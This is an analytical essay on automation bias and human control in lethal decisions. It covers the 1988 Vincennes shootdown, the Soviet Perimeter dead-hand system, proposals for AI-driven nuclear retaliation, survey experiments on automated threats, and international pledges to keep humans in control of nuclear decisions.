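On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, is the main source. It clears the captain and gives Iran much of the blame, verdicts that deserve some caution because the military was investigating itself. Its evidence about the displays is much stronger, because it comes from the ship's data tapes and contradicts the crew's accounts.

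Aegis detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes later, the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code on a separate indicator and announced a possible F-14 fighter. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was also an air base. The supervisor had left the indicator aimed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

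One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the schedule the crew checked. Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's warnings, probably because the pilot was not listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

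| | Data recorded by Aegis | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Only a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code matching Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at about 10 miles | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor | Turning off its route to attack |

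The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. When Rogers decided to fire, he had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and of the supposed descent for only 20 to 30 seconds. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. At least one of them was recalling a real reading, but Aegis recorded it 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreckage was falling.

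### Too much trust in Aegis, or too little?

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object. But Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. In their later West Point study, they go further and describe the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct output.

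Members of the crew labelled the aircraft an "F-14", which rules out Kania's version. Aegis did not identify it as either civilian or military. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that identifying the type of aircraft was still "a matter for human judgment".

The other reading fits the evidence on altitude better. The consoles showed the correct altitude, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But "rejected" implies that the crew considered the data and overruled them, and the two most important people, Rogers and his air-warfare adviser, apparently never looked. The large screens could not show altitude, and Rogers was watching the gunboats and normally left the small numerical display to others. The adviser had the altitude on his console but passed on the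 report of a descent without checking it. He trusted his colleagues and said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them".

Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had already decided the aircraft was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Three others supported his report, but people on the same voice circuit can share an error, just as sensors can, and Crowe could not tell whether the three had reached the same conclusion independently.

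Misplaced trust in equipment played a smaller part. The supervisor took a momentary code on his indicator at face value, and anyone who then glanced at the large screen saw the label "F-14" but not the weak evidence for it.

The altitude error may not have decided the outcome. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have looked dangerous even while climbing. The captain of USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not in the gun battle, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

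Recent experience also gave the crew reason to think the aircraft was military. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the week ending 13 July. Ships presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the record of challenges was a poor guide to how much of the air traffic was commercial.

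### Similar machines in two services

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because both can track targets, identify them and fire without human input, yet the Army and Navy organised their crews very differently. The Navy can switch on automatic functions separately, such as querying aircraft in one area, and several qualified sailors help identify a track. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, and the Army's drills rewarded speed. The failures fit this contrast, as Patriot crews accepted a machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew relied on one another and overlooked correct data.

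The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of organisation. Patriot crews were preparing for ballistic missiles, which leave less time than aircraft do. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism also comes from a 1991 training manual, which dates from three years after the shootdown. Doubting a machine also does not always make people slower to fire. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but says the crew must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives.

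Nor did relying on people prevent the deadlier mistake. The Vincennes killed some 290 people, and the two Patriot shootdowns killed three.

The way Rogers had arranged his crew contributed to the error. He had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and also had him report to the task force by radio. An inexperienced officer took over coordinating the ship's air defence, which in Crist's view removed a check on reports from subordinates. The petty officer effectively took on that role. The voice circuit was also so busy that people struggled to pass on information. Each arrangement had a sensible purpose, and Crist did not think Rogers could have foreseen the result.

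### Trained crews under real threat

These crews had trained on their systems, unlike most people in laboratory studies of automation bias, and at least the Vincennes crew and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were in danger themselves. They still failed to check information that could have corrected their mistakes. The cases also involve dangers that a test of one person at one screen would miss, such as an order whose effect depends on a setting at another post. Rogers had to act on what trusted subordinates told him, as a president would in a nuclear alarm.

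But the cases cannot show how often trained crews make such mistakes, or whether stress usually makes people trust machines more or less. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistaken shots would run from about 2% to 52%. The count also leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot crews correctly left alone. An operator's decision to doubt a wrong classification and hold fire rarely prompts an inquiry, so the public record is bound to contain far more about crews who failed.

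## Systems built to retaliate without the leadership

A dead-hand system is designed to ensure nuclear retaliation after an attack has killed the national leadership or cut it off. It is meant for a war in which nobody is left to consult before firing, whereas the Patriot crews could ask their commanders. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s and Russia apparently still has. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe.

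### How Perimeter works

Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct the sequence mainly from what former Soviet officers said after the Cold War:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors across the country look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, the centre of the Soviet military command.
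4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes directly to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the missiles still in their silos.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives a different account of the fourth step, in which the system waits only while the link to the General Staff works. If the link works and no more explosions follow, the system shuts down, because someone is alive to give orders. If the link is dead, authority passes to the bunker at once. This difference affects the risk of an accident, because a wait would give engineers some time to repair a broken line.

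### Whether a person makes the last decision

The accounts differ most on the final step. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains interviews with four men who knew about the system. A fifth witness, Valery Yarynich, was a colonel who worked on Perimeter and was Thompson's main source.

| Witness | Position | Did the system exist? | What would launch the command rockets? |
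|---|---|---|---|
| Yarynich | Colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces | Yes | An officer in the bunker |
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the same forces | Yes | Sensors, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Kataev | Official in the Communist Party's defence department | Yes, by the early 1980s | Sensors, once the leadership had released a block |
| Surikov | Missile engineer who designed the sensor trigger | The trigger "was never realized" | Not applicable |
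| Danilevich | General Staff officer | The leadership rejected the idea as too dangerous | Not applicable |

Danilevich also contradicted himself. Earlier in the same interview he had described a rocket that would signal "automatic use" of the remaining weapons after a massive attack.

Most likely, the Soviets built the command rockets, designed a fully automatic trigger for them, and then chose to rely on officers in a bunker instead. Hoffman gives this version and says the officers had a checklist of three conditions. West Hawaii Today (2012) also calls the system partially automatic and says it went on combat duty in 1985. This sequence would explain why Surikov said his trigger never came into being, even though Yarynich's system did.

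Korobushin's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. According to Surikov, Marshal Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own advice, yet Korobushin told the same interviewers that such a system was in place. He mentioned it to show that an American plan for selective nuclear strikes would have been futile, so he had a motive for making retaliation sound certain. Hines and colleagues also worked from notes in both interviews, and those notes could easily have omitted the difference between sensors that launch a rocket and sensors that tell an officer to launch one. But Kataev's more detailed account agrees with Korobushin's, so nobody outside Russia can rule out a fully automatic version.

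Russian officials have revealed little about the system since. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place, but on lower alert. According to War on the Rocks, senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. Neither description shows whether a person still makes the final decision, and the improvement could be anything from better radios to more automation.

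### The argument for a dead hand

A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack and leave nobody to retaliate has to decide immediately whether a warning is real. The blog Russian Defense Policy summarises a Russian commentator's picture of that moment. Three ageing leaders have seconds to think and try the hotline, but the American president can't come to the phone because he is playing golf, or perhaps is already in his bunker.

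If retaliation will happen even without them, leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes before they launch. One of Thompson's sources, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch early. This would also explain why the Soviets never told the Americans about Perimeter, since a secret system can reassure the leaders who have it even though it cannot deter an enemy.

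Requiring a nuclear explosion before retaliating, as Perimeter does, is a useful protection against false alarms. The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because no nuclear weapon exploded during any of them.

But the Soviet Union built Perimeter in addition to launch on warning. Korobushin said his control systems were meant mainly to allow a launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow would take 13 seconds to reach every launch site. The leadership could therefore spend more than ten minutes deciding and still launch before the first impact.

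It is also doubtful how much Perimeter reassured anyone. Danilevich said that after a 1972 exercise showed the political leaders what an American first strike would do, they never really asked what the nuclear planners were doing. Perimeter could give a leader a reason to wait only if he knew about it and trusted it.

### How it could launch by mistake

Someone first has to decide that a crisis is serious enough to switch the system on, and that judgment can be wrong. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American power to determine when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply data that confirmed the leaders' fears, and the results made the leaders more afraid. Leaders misled in this way might activate a dead hand when the threat was much smaller than they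 believed.

When the interviewers asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis. This is a good answer for peacetime, but a sensor error is most dangerous when the system is on.

It also matters whether the system requires all the sensor signals or only one. Korobushin spoke of a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, but Kataev listed the signals as alternatives. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 spread radiation without the flash or pressure wave of a nuclear explosion. A system that required all the signals would not have responded to the accident, but one that required only one might have, if it had been switched on and had also lost contact with Moscow.

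The system could also respond wrongly to an explosion that the sensors had detected correctly. One of the country's own warheads might explode in an accident, or an enemy might fire a single weapon at a military base as a warning. Sensors that measure light and shock cannot identify who fired the weapon. Korobushin described a system that would launch all the remaining missiles, and Kataev said the plan assumed they would be aimed at economic targets and infrastructure. There was apparently no provision for a limited response, or for leaders who had survived but were out of contact and wanted to negotiate.

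Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact has the same weakness as requiring two kinds of sensor, because one event can falsely satisfy both conditions. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, and the link to the General Staff has a 1% chance of failing for long enough to count as a loss of contact. If these failures are independent, both occur in one crisis in 10,000. Now suppose that one crisis in 20 includes a heavy conventional attack on the capital, which always cuts the link and has a 10% chance of causing a false sensor report. Both failures then occur in at least one crisis in 200, or 50 times as often. These numbers are illustrative, but a conventional war is when a government would have the system on.

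The officer in the Perimeter bunker would be the last safeguard. Petrov could tell his superiors that he thought the alarm was false and wait to see whether radar confirmed an attack. The Perimeter officer could not ask anyone, because losing contact is one of the conditions for launching. He would have a checklist, a report of nuclear explosions and a silent line, and a conventional attack could also have silenced the line. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Such doubt makes an accidental war less likely and retaliation less certain.

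### A dead hand for the United States

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own system of this kind. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the command system before the president could order retaliation (summarised in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

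Proposals to automate retaliation address a real weakness, since an arsenal is useless if no order can reach it. But an automated order does not protect the missiles, and it comes too late if an attack has already destroyed them. To launch them before they are destroyed, the system would have to act on warning of an attack. It would then lose Perimeter's main advantage, which is waiting for an explosion, and would face the base-rate problem again.

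War on the Rocks argues that the United States should instead strengthen its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Missile submarines at sea already provide much of this ability, and nobody has to send them an order within minutes.

A submarine crew still needs a valid launch order, and having submarines does not guarantee that one will arrive. A president can authorise other people to give the order, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American network from 1968 that could finish transmitting a launch order after a person had started it, even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. An officer with delegated authority might launch without good reason, but could at least listen to the radio and wait a day before deciding.

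A breakthrough in finding submarines would weaken this reply. Even then, better-hidden weapons and more ways of communicating with them would address the problem directly, while a dead hand would add a new way for a war to start by accident. A War on the Rocks article argues that the United States should explicitly rule out such systems, although the country's existing commitment to keep a human in the loop already appears to forbid them.

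### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was a secret defence against a first strike. A government could also announce an automated system and use it to get its way in a dispute.

Nuclear threats are often hard to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons, because a country that carried one out would invite its own destruction. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing a launch decision to a computer could work the same way. A leader may back down when the moment comes, but a program will launch regardless of the consequences unless its designers have made it take them into account.

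A government may gain from having a machine carry out its nuclear threats, while the risk of nuclear war rises for everyone. Suppose an opponent would defy a human leader's threat half the time, and the leader would carry it out 10% of the time. The chance of nuclear use is then 5%. If a machine would carry out the threat 90% of the time, the opponent might defy it in only 10% of disputes. The government would then get its way in 90% of disputes instead of half, but the chance of nuclear use would rise to 9%, not counting accidents. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the opponent would have to defy the machine no more than about once in 18 disputes.

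A state that threatens automated retaliation also has to convince its opponent that the system exists, which is difficult because software is hard to display. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a driver tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that no state is likely to share the source code, and that states would have a reason to bluff. Bluffing is fairly safe for the state that does it, but it leads opponents to doubt such claims, and one of them might then ignore a real system.

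### What British voters and politicians said

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In the third, he added that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Participants who read either nuclear threat also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders and, in the third version, that the system was on.

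The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Each read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats. The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read all three versions. The table shows the effect of automating the nuclear threat, compared with keeping the same threat under human control.

| Measure | Public (first study) | Members of Parliament |
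|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | 0.6 points higher, which could be chance |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, which could be chance |

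In their second study, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. They removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

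Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because participants saw it as more dangerous and became more willing to raise defence spending. Automating the threat did not significantly increase either effect.

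The result for the politicians is the most relevant and the least secure. Nine percentage points of 117 people is only about ten members of Parliament. The politicians were also no more convinced that Russia would carry out the automated threat, although that belief was supposed to be the reason for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to excuse to voters if the threat came from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The 2026 article's statement that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective" is therefore too simple for this group.

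All three studies used one country and one crisis, and participants' answers had no consequences. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the machine was real, which would be one of the hardest questions for an actual government. The surveys show that an automated threat might change some opinions, but not that it would make a cabinet back down.

More worryingly, the politicians on average put the chance of a nuclear launch at only 39% if NATO crossed the line, even though they had read that the automatic system was on. A system that worked as Putin described would launch almost every time. If real leaders made the same estimate, they might cross the line because they expected someone in Moscow to stop the system.

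### The states with the strongest motive

The Soviets had a reason to accept these risks because they feared for their arsenal. Surikov said that the military and civilian leaders who really understood the Soviet forces did not believe they could survive an American attack and respond effectively. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Danilevich said that Soviet submarines were the country's reserve for retaliation, but that they were noisy and American sensors could track them. "You can hear us, but we cannot hear you," he said of the two navies. He said that submarines carried 60% of American nuclear strength and 30% of Soviet nuclear strength.

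By the same reasoning, the states most likely to automate today have small or exposed arsenals, few submarines that can hide, and leaders whom an enemy could kill in one strike. Horowitz and colleagues add governments that fear a coup, because automation lets a few trusted people control the weapons without relying on many officers. Schwartz and Horowitz add states that are losing a conventional war and might gamble on a nuclear threat.

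North Korea fits much of this description. A law it passed in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not mention a machine, and officers with standing orders could carry out the strike. China's position is less clear. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and were investing in AI partly for that reason. But China's arsenal has since grown a great deal, which should make it less afraid of losing all its nuclear weapons in a first strike.

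A large arsenal does not guarantee restraint, as Russia has kept Perimeter long after the crisis that produced it. A state may also keep such a system out of habit, or because officials who have called it "improved" would find it awkward to switch it off.

Insecure states are also likely to have the worst equipment for the task. A poor country with a small arsenal will usually have fewer satellites and radars and less reliable communications than the United States, so its automated system would have less data to help it recognise a mistake. Rivals can increase the danger by threatening the country's leaders or hunting its missiles, even if they only want to protect themselves.

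## Safeguards and rules for keeping human judgment in the decision

Governments have responded to these dangers mostly with promises. Nearly all of the promises contain the words "human control", but they cover different steps from the first sensor report to the launch. Some cover only the leader's decision, while a few also cover the information the leader relies on.

### What governments have promised

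The broadest American promise is in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, "informing" covers early warning, because the president would learn of an attack from the warning system. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, quotes the pledge in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* but says it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data.

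Britain promised in June 2022 to ensure that, however it used AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". This puts a politician in charge but leaves open how the politician would learn what was happening. A month later, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that their paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department put the same promise in its first draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

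China was slower to commit. In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a non-binding blueprint to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. That wording covers the decision but not the information that leads to it, and this narrower scope may have made the agreement possible.

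U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for 2025, begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, which supports using AI to secure early warning networks and for planning. It then sets out a policy that AI should not compromise the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions". This means that somebody has to do something before a launch can proceed, so a system that fires unless a person stops it would violate the principle. But the section concerns orders the president has already given, and it sets no test, reporting duty or penalty.

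| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | The weapons, through political leaders | It does not say |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, if read literally |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
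| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, but it is not binding |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026, as Bessent described them | Major military operations | Unknown, because neither government has explained the agreement |

The UN resolution in the table, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), is the most demanding of these texts. It demanded human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines stating that no such system would "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to tell other countries how they put this into practice. The United Nations records the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six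 of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

The votes against the resolution don't reliably show what these governments think of human control. Britain and France both voted no, even though the preamble cites their promise with approval. They may have objected to the resolution's language on disarmament, or to the Assembly making any demands about their command systems. To explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had supported a similar text a year earlier.

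Talks in 2026 produced few written commitments. The United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The five-yearly conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Negotiators had already dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command, which InDepthNews says only Russia had opposed. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

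### What Trump and Xi agreed

In May 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) urged President Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons with Xi and to have experts from both sides work out the details. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these results, along with a memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries would soon conclude. The list contains nothing about AI and nuclear weapons and does not define an AI incident. A channel that let one side quickly ask the other about a strange launch could be more useful during an alarm than another pledge.

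Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. Bessent also said that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

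Bessent's version covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, so it is broader than the 2024 statement. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

It is unclear whether the American wording of 2022 still stands. In March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the present commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. Neither commander's remark, nor Bessent's, repeats the promise about actions that inform the president. These omissions do not mean the promise has been withdrawn, but anyone who cites the 2022 review as current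 policy is relying on a document from the previous administration.

### When a person approves what a machine reports

Lin describes a chain of command in which software processes the satellite and radar data, judges whether an attack is under way, and sends a confident recommendation to the national leader, who says yes or no. No other person takes part. This arrangement would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop or in political control, even though everything the leader knew about the attack would have come from the software.

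Suppose a president would approve 30% of the launches that such a system confidently recommends. If the president has no other information, a false alarm looks exactly like a real attack, so the president would launch on 30% of the false alarms and 30% of the real attacks. The president's reluctance would prevent 70% of the mistaken launches, which is a very large benefit. But the president would have no way to tell which alarms were mistaken, and a more trusting president would prevent fewer mistaken launches.

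Suppose officers compare each alarm with a sensor feed the software has not processed, and they pass on 95% of real attacks but only 5% of false alarms. The difference between these two rates is a reasonable measure of how much human judgment contributes. In Lin's example, the difference is close to zero. It is never zero in practice, because a president also knows the political situation and can ask why an enemy would attack now.

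Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither has a firm definition, but he thinks they at least direct attention to what the person is supposed to do. He also argues that, accuracy aside, humans should keep control because wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in the decision, and somebody with no horror of nuclear war is probably the wrong person to make it.

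The promises also look narrower when compared with the Pentagon's description of nuclear command, which Shanahan summarises. It has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. The Biden–Xi statement covers deciding, and section 1638 mainly covers directing the forces. But false alarms arise in monitoring, and planners write the president's options long before a crisis. Only a promise about "informing" decisions covers monitoring and planning.

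### Why pledges are hard to verify

Countries could often observe the weapons that nuclear arms control limited. Satellites photographed missile silos and submarines under construction, and governments could watch one another's missile tests. Lin argues that AI cannot be observed this way because companies and armed forces develop it indoors. An inspector would have to examine the code actually running on a computer to know what the computer was doing, and a government determined to cheat could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. He concludes that a limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

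Even an honest inspection would soon be out of date, because engineers can replace software the day after the inspectors leave. The same equipment may work with or without human approval. Patriot, for example, had both automatic and semi-automatic modes, so an inspector could have watched a crew approve every shot in an exercise and learned little about which mode the crew would use in a war. Governments also have a legitimate reason to refuse such inspections, since an enemy who knew exactly how the warning software worked could deceive it more easily.

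A state has trouble proving whether it has an automated launch system. This is equally true when it wants to threaten others with one and when it has promised not to build one.

Lin concludes from this that nations should not rely on mutual agreements to forgo AI in their nuclear forces. That seems right for agreements that would leave a country exposed if its rival cheated. But a country that promises to keep people in control of its own weapons mostly protects itself from its own accidents, so it would have good reason to keep the promise even if others broke theirs. An engineer or officer who objects to a risky system can also cite the promise, and a legislature can ask how the armed forces are carrying it out.

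In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests extending the Biden–Xi agreement to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make the promise separately if a joint statement is too difficult. She also recommends talks about how each state sees the role of AI in its nuclear systems. These talks cannot verify software, but they could reveal misunderstandings, since two governments that both promise "human control" may have very different arrangements in mind.

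### The case for AI in early warning

Messmer makes the most common argument for using AI in warning systems, which is that a model can examine more data and find patterns faster than a person, so leaders might have more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Lin adds that AI could help resolve conflicting signals more quickly. Both also warn of false alarms, and Messmer points to the shortage of data from nuclear crises.

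AI can save only a limited amount of time, because radar cannot confirm a missile's track until the missile rises into view, and software cannot make that happen sooner. Software can only speed up the work done after the data arrive, which took officers less than six minutes in November 1979. AI might therefore save a few minutes. That could still be a substantial improvement for a president with fewer than ten minutes to decide, provided nobody used the time to speed up the response instead.

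Software that predicted an attack before launch, from missiles being fuelled or submarines leaving port, could save much more time. But the prediction would be only a guess about intentions, because a country can make the same preparations for an exercise or as a precaution.

A program that raises an alarm on a fainter or shorter signal will usually detect an attack sooner, but it will also react to more harmless events. Better software can provide both earlier detection and fewer false alarms, but commanders then have to choose how much of each they want. If they fear a surprise attack more than a mistake, they may use the entire improvement to detect attacks sooner.

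Lin lists six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes have small consequences.
- Companies already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a known right answer to check it against.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Something independent can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance, in which software suggests replacing a part before it breaks, meets nearly all of them. Another of his examples does too. In that one, software continuously checks records on people with access to nuclear weapons and flags signs of trouble such as debts or drug use. Most flags would presumably be false alarms, because dangerous insiders are rare, but a supervisor would have days to look into each one.

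Lin's conditions favour using AI for parts of early warning while leaving the overall judgment to people. Software that identifies the type of a single missile can learn from cases where the right answer is known, and designers can keep it separate from the sensor feeds. Software that declares a nuclear attack has no such cases to learn from, leaves little time for review, and could contribute to a catastrophic mistake.

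In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that AI should forecast how an enemy would react but have no authority over launches or targets. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, imagines a model estimating China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

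Peters writes that if AI can predict these reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. His argument is strong because planners already guess at such reactions, often without stating any odds, and a model might identify a possibility they had missed.

But nobody can check whether the condition is true. His hypothetical forecast gives a 12% chance of nuclear use. To tell with ordinary statistical confidence whether the real chance was 12% or twice that, analysts would need the results of some 50 to 70 comparable strikes, and there have been none. A commander might reasonably approve the attack at 2% and refuse it at 12%, so an error too small to detect could change the decision. This use also fails Lin's condition about right answers. He singles out assessing intent as risky, and considers AI less suited to recommending courses of action than to problems with measurable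 outcomes. Listing possible Chinese reactions and the reasons for each, without percentages, would keep much of the benefit.

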